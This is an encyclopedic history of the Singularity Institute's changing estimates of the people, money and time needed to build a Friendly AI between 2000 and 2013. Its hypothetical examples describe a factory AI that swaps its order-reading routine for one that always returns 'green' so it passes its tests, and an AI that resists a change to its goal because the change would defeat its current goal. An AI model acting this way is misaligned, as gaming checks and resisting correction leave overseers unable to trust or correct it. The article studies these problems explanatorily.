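# How the Singularity Institute's Estimates of the Effort Needed for Friendly AI Changed, 2000–2013

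## The Singularity Institute and the parts of an effort estimate

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is the former name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 to build what they called a Friendly AI, an artificial intelligence that would benefit people and improve itself until it far surpassed them. Over the next thirteen years, the institute's leaders changed their view of how much work this would take. At first they thought a small programming team could do it from a written design. Later they looked for a few exceptional mathematicians, and by 2013 they had turned to foundational research with no stated end.

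Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute was founded. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, gives the purpose the institute stated on its tax form until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." Yudkowsky was blunter in the summer of 2000, when Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence) or to exercise a belief system. Atkins (2000) quoted his reply in a message of 3 September: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

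MIRI's own history has a different emphasis. It describes the founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and says Yudkowsky realised only between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem. The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem, because the institute used the word "Friendly" early but did not yet think that making an AI Friendly would take much extra work. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article, describes that work as small compared with the effort of making an AI at all. Anyone who believed this could pursue speed and safety together without feeling much tension between them.

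The institute kept its original name until 30 January 2013. The month before, Singularity University had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to take a name that people would not confuse with the buyer's. MIRI (2013) gave further reasons for the name it chose. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's activities change over time. The institute had itself just moved its rationality training to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality, leaving research as its only focus. MIRI described its mission as unchanged, although its purpose in 2000 was to create the AI and in 2013 was to ensure that the AI's creation "benefits society".

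### Seed AI, general intelligence and Friendly AI

A self-modifying program rewrites its own code, sometimes including the parts that choose its actions. An early example is Eurisko, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which worked by rules of thumb and could revise them. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) rated Eurisko the best AI then in existence and credited it with promising results in game-playing and chip design. He later conceded in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that the results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated.

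A seed AI carries self-modification much further. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, credits Yudkowsky with the term and defines it as a general AI that keeps rewriting its own source code without human help. It starts out less capable than a person and redesigns itself repeatedly, using each gain to make the next, until it passes human ability. In an April 2001 statement, preserved as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Singularity Institute gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. The idea appeals to anyone estimating how many programmers are needed, because people have to write only the first version and the AI does most of the work of getting from there to superhuman ability.

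"General" here means able to handle the range of problems that people can, whereas a chess program handles only chess. Artificial general intelligence is usually abbreviated as AGI. In the 2002 paper, written for a book with that phrase in its title, Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence comes from many specialised parts rather than any single principle. These parts depend on one another as organs do, and a body without a heart stops working rather than working slightly worse. If so, a team cannot wait for one great insight, and has to get many parts right before it sees much intelligence. Yudkowsky also gave a rule for judging the size of the job, which is that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after one has allowed for the rule. Taken literally, this means that every estimate is too low, including those already corrected for it.

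Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI by behaviour, as actions that benefit people and do not harm them, by any AI advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The definition is demanding because it includes AIs far beyond the human level. It therefore rules out safeguards that depend on the AI being dim or misinformed, which might work well at first but would fail later. The institute did not trust restraints either. *What is Friendly AI?* states, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." By 2010 the definition had moved from actions to motives. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement".

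An AI with good goals should turn down any change that would spoil them, as long as it can correctly work out what the change will do. Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill, and were told what it does, he would refuse it. Keeping an AI's goals stable is difficult because the AI has to work out the effects of each change correctly.

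An AI can lose a good goal by taking a shortcut that passes its tests. Suppose a factory's AI has the goal of painting each car the colour its buyer ordered. While looking for ways to save time, it finds that every order on file is for green, so it replaces the slow routine that reads the order with a line that always returns "green". It tests the new version on the orders on file and finds no errors. From then on, it judges further changes by whether they produce green cars. When an order for red arrives, it judges the old routine to be slower and to produce the wrong colour.

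*What is Friendly AI?* describes a companion case in which the programmers themselves give the AI the absolute goal of painting cars green. When the factory then decides on red, the AI resists the change of goal because it predicts that its future self would paint cars red, which is a failure by its current goal. A Friendly AI therefore has to keep its goals when it edits itself and still let people correct them. The article proposed that the AI treat its stated goal as a probable guess at what its programmers meant, so that it would treat a correction as better information.

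Yudkowsky and colleagues supposed that a self-improving AI might need to make a million code changes in sequence without a catastrophic error. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 63 per cent. Keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in a hundred million per change. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, because code runs on a chip whose behaviour is almost perfectly predictable.

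Friendliness theory is the knowledge needed to specify good goals and keep them stable. It is separate from the program that would implement it. A team could have the theory without having written the program, and the institute feared that other projects might build a working program without the theory.

### What an effort estimate contains

An effort estimate states what it will take to get something done. A complete one has five parts:

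- the thing to be delivered
- the number of people
- the kind of people
- the time they will need (one person's full-time work for one year is a person-year)
- what somebody must know before the work can start

Estimates in AI have often omitted some of these parts. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer study of artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They expected ten carefully selected scientists, working for two months, to make a significant advance on at least one of several problems. They specified the number and kind of people and the time, but they defined the deliverable loosely and wrote little about what the scientists would have to discover first. Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the Dartmouth estimates as perhaps the most infamous case of underestimating the difficulty of AI.

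In 2000, Yudkowsky quoted another of McCarthy's estimates: AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects." McCarthy was joking, but his serious point was that the kind of people matters. Person-years can be added up only if one person can do another's work, and no number of competent programmers can do the work of an Einstein. Yudkowsky hoped that part of the list was already done, and that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and "1.0 Drexlers" would finish it. Eric Drexler had worked out the case for nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, and Yudkowsky aspired to play the same role for AI.

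The most important part of an effort estimate is what must be known beforehand, because the other figures depend on it. Building a bridge differs from proving an unproved theorem in this respect. An engineer planning a bridge can survey the river banks, look up the strength of steel and consult the records of similar bridges. An estimate of 200 people for three years, or 600 person-years, may be wrong by half, but a larger crew will usually shorten the job, and the money spent will produce a bridge.

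Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat stated around 1637, holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 after about eight years of work, almost all of it alone, and Richard Taylor helped him close the last gap. The proof therefore took around ten person-years of direct work, far less than the bridge. But nobody in 1900 could have justified that estimate. Wiles's approach depended on a conjecture about elliptic curves that mathematicians began to formulate only in the 1950s, and nobody had firmly connected it to Fermat's problem before Ken Ribet did so in 1986. A hundred mathematicians hired in 1900 to prove the theorem would probably have failed, even if they produced a lot of interesting mathematics along the way.

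A headcount loses its meaning as an estimate of effort when every known approach might fail. Suppose a problem has twenty known approaches, each takes one person-year to try, and exactly one works. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 person-years on average and 20 at worst, and twenty people can finish in a year. Now suppose there is only an even chance that the twenty include one that works. Twenty people can still try them all in a year, but half the time they find no solution, and the estimate doesn't cover what to do next. More staff will get through the list faster and may think of approaches to add, but they don't guarantee that it includes one that works.

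In 2000 Yudkowsky treated the list as complete. The plan foresaw a staff of no more than a couple of dozen in its early years, and it did not rely on finding further genius, because he thought the ideas already in hand were enough. He also expected to look back on this in five years and laugh. A headcount was a reasonable estimate under that assumption, but without it the same headcount would have been closer to the hundred mathematicians of 1900.

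### Forecasts and deadlines

A date in an estimate can be a forecast of when something will probably happen or a deadline by which it must be done to be useful. The deadline may fall well before the forecast date. People who fear a flood in March need a flood wall by then, even if the builders expect to finish in June.

*The Plan to Singularity* contains both sorts of date. Yudkowsky estimated when various technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and nobody intervened. He forecast AI for 2020 and put the point of even odds for nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier. He thought nanotechnology would lead to wars capable of wiping out humanity, so AI had to arrive about ten years earlier than forecast. He therefore set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, which he called "not the most likely date" but "the probable deadline" for achieving AI before more destructive technologies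 arrived.

Yudkowsky's *SITE* (2000), the email that announced the plan on New Year's Day, says only this about timing: "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." That date depended at least as much on a prediction about nanotechnology as on one about AI, but a reader who stopped there could well have taken it for a prediction about AI. The nanotechnology prediction failed, since the weapons Yudkowsky feared did not exist by 2010.

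Caution also makes forecasts later and deadlines earlier. *What is Friendly AI?* says that a cautious futurist predicts AI in thirty years, while a cautious Friendliness researcher assumes that the world will need Friendly AI in five. The futurist wants to avoid promising too much, and the researcher wants to avoid being late. The same article states the institute's belief that true AI "can be created in ten years" and admits that this belief is not cautious. The belief is about what a project could achieve, so it is not a deadline or, strictly, a forecast.

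The main dates of the period are these:

- July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the institute.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design.
- 2006–2009: Yudkowsky writes the Sequences, essays on rationality and AI meant partly to attract researchers.
- November 2012 – April 2013: The institute holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, takes the name MIRI and announces a shift towards mathematical research.

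## The first plan, 2000–2001: from an open-source industry to one private team

The institute's first effort estimate appeared in *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published almost seven months before he co-founded the organisation it proposed. He argued that a mind is "too complex to be developed by any one project" with a realistic amount of money. He therefore wanted the institute to start an industry of companies and volunteers who would do most of the work for reasons of their own.

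He thought earlier AI researchers had misjudged the job because they ran small projects on computers weaker than a modern pocket calculator, and so adopted theories of thought under which projects of that scale could succeed. He expected a real mind to need a great deal of original code. A group working alone would spend its whole budget writing and testing a few simple algorithms and the crudest of the tools it needed.

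Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and improve, offered a way round this. In a closed project every good idea adds to the cost, because somebody on the staff has to carry it out, but Yudkowsky reasoned that in an open one a good idea attracts more programmers. He expected an investor to insist on secrecy. The project would then have ten full-time developers, whereas an open one might have one and a thousand volunteers, and he thought the ten would probably get less done.

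He did not want to depend on goodwill, though, so he proposed something businesses would pay for: AI that made ordinary software cheaper to write. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so a tool that cut its cost would find buyers, who would then have a motive to improve it. His model was the World Wide Web, where small teams had written the core protocols and everyone else had supplied the pages.

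### From Flare to a seed AI

The route had fourteen stages. Yudkowsky worked them out backwards from a finished seed AI, asking what would have to exist before it. The first stage was Flare, a programming language that existed only as half a megabyte of his private notes. Flare would store programs in XML, a text format that wraps each item of data in labels, so that a person or another program could annotate any part of the code without disturbing the rest. For example, a line that calculated a customer's tax might carry a label naming the relevant regulation. If the regulation changed, a programmer could search for that label to find every line that needed attention.

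Aicore, which he meant to develop alongside Flare, was an early, simple form of the AI itself. It would consist of modules, each covering one subject, which he called domdules (short for "domain modules"). Each module had to represent its subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts bore on a goal, and invent something that met the goal. One of his example subjects was a company's cash flow. A module for it might store the payments, notice that the balance drops every March, connect this to the goal of staying solvent, and devise a payment schedule that avoids the drop. The programmer would write the parts specific to cash flow, and Aicore would supply the general reasoning.

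Programming was the most important subject. People have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a module for code might do much better. Once its modules understood Flare well enough, it would be able to translate programs from one language to another and rewrite them to run faster. He called this stage the self-optimising compiler, after the programs that turn what people write into instructions for a machine. Aicore was itself a program, so from then on it would be able to work on its own code.

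The institute would not build Elisson, the seed AI proper, until the thirteenth stage, using the best Aicore then available. If Elisson looked promising, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days to run it, at a cost of perhaps a couple of million dollars.

The plan relied on a seed AI to finish the job, but Yudkowsky did not expect self-improvement alone to get it that far. People would have to do a lot of work first, and the hardest of it would come near the end. In one stage, AIs would swap useful pieces of code through a worldwide pool, and he worried that this would produce every easy gain in the first two days and then nothing interesting. He thought that even the third version of Aicore would be superb at optimising its own code but unable to do science. Elisson would need "an immense amount of ultra-top-flight brainpower" from people.

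### Two developers and $300,000

Yudkowsky estimated that starting would cost around $100,000, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for at least three years. This would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky himself to work on the first version of Aicore. That comes to six person-years at $50,000 each, which had to cover equipment and legal fees as well as pay. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that he used for comparison, had spent $404,000 in 1997 alone.

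These costs covered only the start of the project. Yudkowsky warned in the same pages that the Singularity was not likely to happen "with only two full-time programmers". The two programmers were meant to produce something good enough to attract more money and volunteers. He described four levels of funding and what each would support, but said his numbers might not even be the right order of magnitude.

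| Money | What it would support |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit that could accept donations |
| Roughly $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| Roughly $10 million | Development teams, writers, a paid evangelist and perhaps a minimal version of the Elisson project |
| Roughly $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Research in cognitive science, rapid development of Elisson and large-scale publicity |

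The top level was the only one at which he wrote that the institute should "definitely" reach the Singularity. At $50,000 a person-year, $10 million buys 200 person-years, or two dozen people for a little over eight years. The top level buys between 2,000 and 20,000 person-years. These figures are upper limits, because some of the money would have gone on computers and publicity, but they still suggest a full project far larger than the six person-years in the opening budget.

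The couple of dozen staff Yudkowsky foresaw in the institute's early years belong around the third level. He doubted they could finish by 2010 but thought they probably could with unlimited time, so he saw extra money mainly as a way to finish sooner. These sums exclude the unpaid volunteers and the companies of the new AI industry, which were supposed to contribute more than the institute did. The plan gives no figure for the total effort, and he probably could not have estimated it, since the size of the industry depended on how well the first products sold.

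Yudkowsky was more definite about the kind of people he needed. Flare's first version was conventional enough for "any competent and creative programmer" to take over once he had written it up, which he expected to take about a month. He did not believe a team could turn his ideas for Aicore into a working design without help from someone with his unusual abilities. Hiring could therefore speed up Flare, but progress on the AI depended on him, at least until he found a replacement. He described finding a replacement as one of his lifelong ambitions.

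### How the plan arrived at 2010

Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year and to have one stable enough for AI work within one to two years. Aicore would do something impressive two to three years after he handed Flare over, and volunteers would then spend another year extending it before businesses could use it. He did not expect many users in less than four years. If the industry existed by then, he wrote, "it should be possible to do the rest of the work in six."

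The four years and the six years add up to ten, which gives 2010. He estimated the four years by adding up tasks, though he called all his development times "wild guesses". The six years were the time left before the deadline, and they had to cover most of the fourteen stages, including the hardest. He declined to schedule anything beyond the first versions of Flare and Aicore because he would almost certainly have to revise such plans completely.

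Yudkowsky set the deadline because he feared a nanotechnology war. Drexler had reportedly predicted nanotechnology for 2015. Yudkowsky adjusted this date for later developments and estimated a 65 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2007 and 2015, with even odds by 2012. After reports of new breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

On those numbers, an AI finished in 2010 would have had about an even chance of arriving too late, which explains why he preferred 2005. If the remaining 35 per cent in his earlier estimate splits evenly between the years before 2007 and the years after 2015, nanotechnology had roughly a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2007. The later revision increased that risk, but 2005 was still much safer than 2010. He still called the 2005 date "damned tenuous".

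Yudkowsky gave little argument in the plan for his forecast of AI in 2020, but he had explained on a mailing list in September 1999 that the date reflected how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things". His proposal to save ten years therefore depended partly on money and volunteers and partly on his belief that he had better ideas than the rest of the field.

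### *Coding a Transhuman AI* and the private team

The better ideas were in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI. He had posted a half-finished version in September 1998. Its joking alternative titles included "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" ("Power" was his word for a being far beyond human intelligence). In June 1999 somebody asked him whether he had started building it. He answered that designing it was fine, but he first had to make sure there was "an Internet capable of running it and a programming community capable of coding it". *The Plan to Singularity* was his proposal for getting both.

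A second version of the design followed in May 2000. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," Yudkowsky announced, though he added that what he had published was only the beginning and he expected to extend it considerably. In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's news site, he wrote that the new version was about how to build a general intelligence and how to deal with the particular problems of one that can rewrite its own code.

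On 1 September 2000 Yudkowsky marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. Timelines gives his reasons as the founding of the institute and a fundamental shift in strategy that followed from the new design. His note at the head of the plan lists the changes. The institute might not need an AI industry, and it did not intend to develop the AI as open source. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, which replaced the whole sequence of technologies from Flare to Elisson. He now thought a seed AI might take "fewer resources than previously thought", and kept the old plan as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he hoped.

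The first revision cut the estimate sharply. In January, Yudkowsky had thought a mind was too complex for any single project that could realistically raise the money, but by September he planned on one private team. He had built nothing in between that would show how much code a seed AI needed. The estimate changed because of a design document, which he was still extending. A better design can reduce the work, but his argument against a single project had been about the effort of writing, testing and debugging, which remains largely unknown until somebody starts to build.

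In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) used the design as an example of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. He quoted a description of version 2.2 as "the first serious attempt to design an AI" that could become smarter than people. He suspected that the design had not held up well, because he knew of no promising later work that built on it, and it did not seem to anticipate machine learning, in which programs acquire their abilities from data. He admitted that he had only skimmed it, but the lack of successors is still a reason to doubt that a theory of general intelligence had arrived in May 2000.

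### Slow neurons and a smaller computer

Yudkowsky also lowered his estimate of the hardware needed over the same period. In October 1999 he had posted a hoped-for timeline to a mailing list (Yudkowsky 1999, *>H: The next 100 months*), in which the institute would borrow all the spare computing power on the planet for one day. The seed AI would start running on 8 January 2008, and the Singularity would arrive at two in the afternoon, with "No time to panic". By January 2000 he had dropped the worldwide network, mainly because he thought it would attract protest and regulation, and was considering renting a supercomputer instead. A year later he thought a Beowulf network would be enough, which is a group of ordinary computers connected to work as one machine.

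He announced this on a mailing list in January 2001, in a discussion of what 2008 might bring. He wrote that he used to picture the whole human race networking its computers to build a seed AI, but had since worked out "how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

His argument for the cut started from how slow neurons are. He assumed that a neuron runs at about 200 steps a second, so someone who reacts to a sight in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. A one-gigahertz processor completes five million cycles in the time of one neural step. He argued that the brain uses most of its enormous parallel power to finish in one step the jobs that a faster machine would do as a series of small steps. A spreadsheet would also need massive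 parallel power to run on a 200-hertz chip.

Looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million shows how much this could save. A fast computer can compare the name with the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain it, and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step would have to compare the name with all million entries at once, which is 50,000 times as many comparisons. If the brain works mostly like the second machine, counting its operations greatly overstates what a computer would need. Yudkowsky had earlier put human equivalence at 10¹⁷ operations a second, and cutting that by three or four orders of magnitude leaves between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

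Some jobs don't shrink like this. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million additions, whether a machine does them in sequence or in parallel. If a tenth of the brain's operations are of this kind, the total can't fall by more than a factor of ten, however much a fast computer saves on the rest. To get a factor of 1,000, at least 99.9 per cent of the operations would have to be avoidable. Yudkowsky made the much weaker claim that the brain used its parallel power "mainly" for serial jobs, and he offered no measurement.

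Samantha Atkins, a participant in the discussion but not a founder of the institute, called the computing argument an interesting theory and wanted to see it written up with data and preferably some peer review. She was sharper about the larger claim, asking "Where is the beef?" and where she could find the development, funding and staffing plans for "one of the grandest projects of all time".

Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written the method down, obtained money or hired anybody, all of which take time. He thought he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than he had been a couple of years earlier, and pointed to the growing detail of his design. He told her she could write up the computing estimate for a journal herself if she thought it a good idea. He said he was not building a career on it, and that his responsibility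 was to make his best guess from what seemed the best argument, whether or not it had been reviewed.

That is a reasonable defence of holding a private opinion, but a weaker defence of a plan, since the institute was about to ask donors and engineers to act on that opinion. Atkins also asked how people with talent or money could get involved, and Yudkowsky listed the steps. The institute would obtain tax-exempt status, and he would work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it. The institute would then raise money, find "highly intelligent engineers" willing to take the job, and begin.

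The plan of January 2000 was vague about its later stages but estimated the cost of the first. A year later, Yudkowsky believed the job was much smaller, but he gave no number of engineers, no budget and no dates. The second step mattered most, because nobody could say how many engineers a design needed until it was detailed enough to divide among them.

### The guess of 2005 to 2020

Garfinkel quotes a statement, which he dates to 2001, that the private team's "final stage AI" would pass human ability "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The statement included the caveat that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. The term "final stage" fits the three-stage seed AI of the revised plan.

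Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, and that he had set the range by moving both ends outward until an arrival outside it no longer seemed very likely. So he had no separate argument for either end.

The plan set 2010 as a deadline, and the 2001 statement gave it as one of the two most likely dates. In between, he had greatly reduced his estimate of the effort needed, while the date had hardly changed, as one would expect if he now thought the work could be done in the time available.

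Garfinkel reads the statement as predicting a substantial chance that the team would build AGI before 2010, and he counts that prediction as failed. The words "probably around 2008 or 2010" support his reading, although the range extended another ten years and the estimate was conditional on funding. The institute had not built such an AI by 2020 either. Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, but in 2001 the institute gave this estimate to potential donors and staff.

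### What became of Flare

The Flare project continued after the plan that had called for it became obsolete. In a 2001 mailing-list discussion, Adrian Tymes pointed out that the plan seemed to need Flare to get beyond its initial stages, yet without a specification nobody could tell how Flare would solve the problems Yudkowsky expected it to solve. Brian Atkins replied that people could rely only on documents on the institute's own website to be up to date. This was a fair warning, since the plan was obsolete, but it didn't answer the question about Flare.

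In July 2001, in *PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky asked how many programmers might be interested in the project and stressed that it had not begun. It formally launched later that month. Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *Fwd: flare announcement* that the institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead it. The language therefore passed to another programmer, as originally planned. According to the project's foreword, which Garfinkel quotes, Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language".

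By August 2001, Flare had a much smaller place in the AI project. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that the milestones for seed AI had "nothing to do with Flare", though he still considered the language necessary. The first milestone was for the parts of the AI to work separately, and the second was for them to work together to produce a single thought, which the programmers would have planned in full detail beforehand. These modest, checkable goals were more useful to an engineer than a date for the Singularity. They also show how early the work still was, seven years before the more likely of the dates on which the AI was expected to surpass human ability.

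The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines. Yudkowsky had rated Flare's first version the easiest and most conventional project on his original list, and had suggested starting with it partly because the institute would need an early success.

### Friendliness in the first estimate

Very little of this effort was for making the AI safe. The announcement of *The Plan to Singularity* included a table of contents with the length of each part. Yudkowsky wrote 28 kilobytes on what to do if nanotechnology came first and 16 on software patents, but no heading mentioned the AI's goals.

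The subject comes up in passing. The second version of Aicore was to have an interim goal system in case the AI began to improve unexpectedly, and the third was to have a fairly complete one, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. Yudkowsky assigned no person, money or time to designing either system. The opening budget paid for one developer on Flare and one on the first version of Aicore.

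Yudkowsky worried more about interference from the institute's own board. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is almost ready to run when a group of donors loses its nerve or starts to demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", a reference to Isaac Asimov's rules for fictional robots. He wanted to leave decisions about the AI's goals to whoever understood it best, and he listed "not meddling with the seed AI" among the necessary risks.

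The neglect followed from the deadline. If nanotechnology was going to destroy the world by default, almost any AI that arrived in time would be an improvement, and Yudkowsky wrote of the kind of Singularity people got, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all." This argument holds only if rushing does not make the AI much more dangerous. If finishing five years sooner lowered the chance of a fatal nanotechnology war by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of a fatal AI by 25, the early AI would be the worse choice. Yudkowsky had estimated with some care when nanotechnology would become dangerous, but he had no estimate of the danger from AI to compare with it.

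By April 2001 the Singularity Institute was analysing three subjects, including "goal architectures for benevolence", according to a notice of its tax-exempt status that the Foresight Institute carried. In June Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a design for such an architecture.

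## Friendliness as a written design, and the decision not to start coding, 2001–2005

*Creating Friendly AI* was the institute's first detailed attempt to treat an AI's goals as an engineering problem. Yudkowsky released version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, a day after the institute published a shorter set of guidelines based on it. The design chapter runs to almost 150 pages in the edition MIRI later issued. It includes injunctions, layers of mistake detection and a hardware "flight recorder", but its central idea concerns how an AI comes to have goals.

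Yudkowsky required that the AI not need explicit instructions for every case, so he did not want its programmers to write a list of rules. An AI that runs a city's traffic meets different situations from one that manages a solar system, and nobody can write down the right action for each situation in advance. He also wanted the AI to work despite its programmers' mistakes. He thought a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them had. He did not expect a real AI to be perfect, but he thought it should still respond to what its programmers intended, including what they intended about its independence from them.

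### How the AI would learn what its programmers meant

Yudkowsky used the term "external reference semantics" for having an AI treat its stated goal as a guess at what its programmers meant. In this design, the real goal lies outside the program, and the programmers' words are evidence about it, much as an astronomer's observations are evidence about a planet's mass.

Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. Suppose some Dexter programmers build an AI to control traffic and tell it to direct cars to the right. The AI considers whether the programmers value driving on the right for its own sake, or value safety and believe that the right is safer. It starts by giving each explanation a probability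 of 50 per cent. The programmers would give the same instruction in either case, so the instruction does not change the probabilities.

The AI then asks the programmers what they would want if the left turned out to be safer, and they answer that they would want the left. Suppose people who care about safety would give this answer nine times in ten, and people who care about the right-hand side itself would give it one time in ten. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the probability that the programmers care about safety becomes

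(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second, independent answer of the same strength would raise it to about 99 per cent. If accident records then show that driving on the left would save lives, the AI has good reason to propose the change, which contradicts its instruction but serves the instruction's purpose. While it is unsure, it also has a reason to ask before it redirects a whole city's traffic, because a wrong guess could do far more harm than asking would.

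The AI can change its goal only because it started with some doubt about it. If the programmers had installed "drive on the right" as a certainty, the same calculation would be (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9), which equals 1. The answer would be surprising, but no answer could change the AI's goal. The traffic AI would be like the factory AI with the absolute goal of painting cars green.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to repair errors in how people had built it. Under what he called causal validity semantics, it would trace its goals back to the events that produced them and judge whether each event was a valid cause. If the traffic AI found that a programmer had typed "right" but meant "left", it would discount the instruction, because a typing slip isn't evidence of what anybody wanted. Loyalty to the Dexter party is harder to judge, because the AI might dismiss it as prejudice or accept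 it as part of what the programmers value, depending on what "valid" means.

The learning rule has a related weakness, because uncertainty keeps an AI correctable only while the AI gives some weight to the right explanation. The AI draws up the list of explanations itself, and the figures of nine in ten and one in ten come from its own model of how people talk. If the programmers care about both safety and journey times, the AI may become 99 per cent sure of an explanation that leaves out one of them, and it will then have less reason to ask.

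### Why the same small team seemed enough

Under this design, the programmers would write the machinery for learning and then answer the AI's questions, while the AI did most of the moral learning itself. According to Yudkowsky, if a later researcher wrote *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a different and better philosophy, a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to follow that philosophy. The first team would therefore not need a finished theory of ethics, and Friendliness could seem like another component to specify and build.

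Yudkowsky was optimistic about the difficulty. He considered a sceptic's story in which somebody asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it turns the Solar System into a computer, killing everyone. He replied that the story alarms people only because everyone recognises the AI's behaviour as unfriendly. He argued that humans already have the complexity needed to make such judgements, so if programmers could build an AI that fully understood that complexity, "there may be no need for design compromises". Building such an AI is most of the work. On timing, he wrote only that AI projects might need some of the recommended features "in the near future" to keep their systems compatible with later ones.

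He also argued that the most advanced projects would have "the brightest AI researchers", who were most likely to be able to handle the problems of Friendly AI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, quoted this argument in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). If it is true, a project that recruits well enough to build an AI does not need a second team to make it safe.

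Yudkowsky next turned to the design of the mind itself, announcing a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on SL4 in April 2002. The draft divided intelligence into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. In a traffic AI, the code would run the machine and a modality would turn camera signals into moving shapes. A concept such as "collision" would pick out a pattern in those shapes, a thought would combine concepts ("that lorry will hit that car"), and deliberation would combine thoughts into a plan to prevent the collision.

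The institute now had two documents by the same author, one on the AI's mind and one on its goals, but both described a single system. A programmer cannot give an AI the goal of reducing collisions until somebody knows how the AI will represent a collision. Even after progress on the mind, therefore, the remaining work on Friendliness might not be a separate, smaller job.

### Hibbard's criticism and the answers to it

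Hibbard posted his critique to SL4 and another AI mailing list on 9 May 2003. His most damaging point about the design was that its guidelines never rigorously defined their crucial terms, "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". Either the programmers or the AI would have to decide what these meant, and he feared that a rich organisation could read its own interests into the terms.

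Yudkowsky (2003) replied "Yes, I know" the next day, in a message headed *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and said a complete theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI knows how to perform. In the traffic example, the theory would have to give a procedure for classifying the instruction as a mistake from data the AI can obtain, rather than simply tell the AI to disregard it. He agreed it was "alarming" that he did not yet have the full specification.

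Hibbard also objected that the AI could not apply the institute's definition of friendliness until it was already superintelligent. The definition required it to know most people well enough to distinguish what all humans share, traits that vary around an average, and individual personality, and then to work towards an ideal altruism based on the first two. Until then, somebody would have to choose the values that guided its learning. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not be acting in the world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer told it. He conceded that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. This added to the work, since the early teaching would shape what the AI later counted as good.

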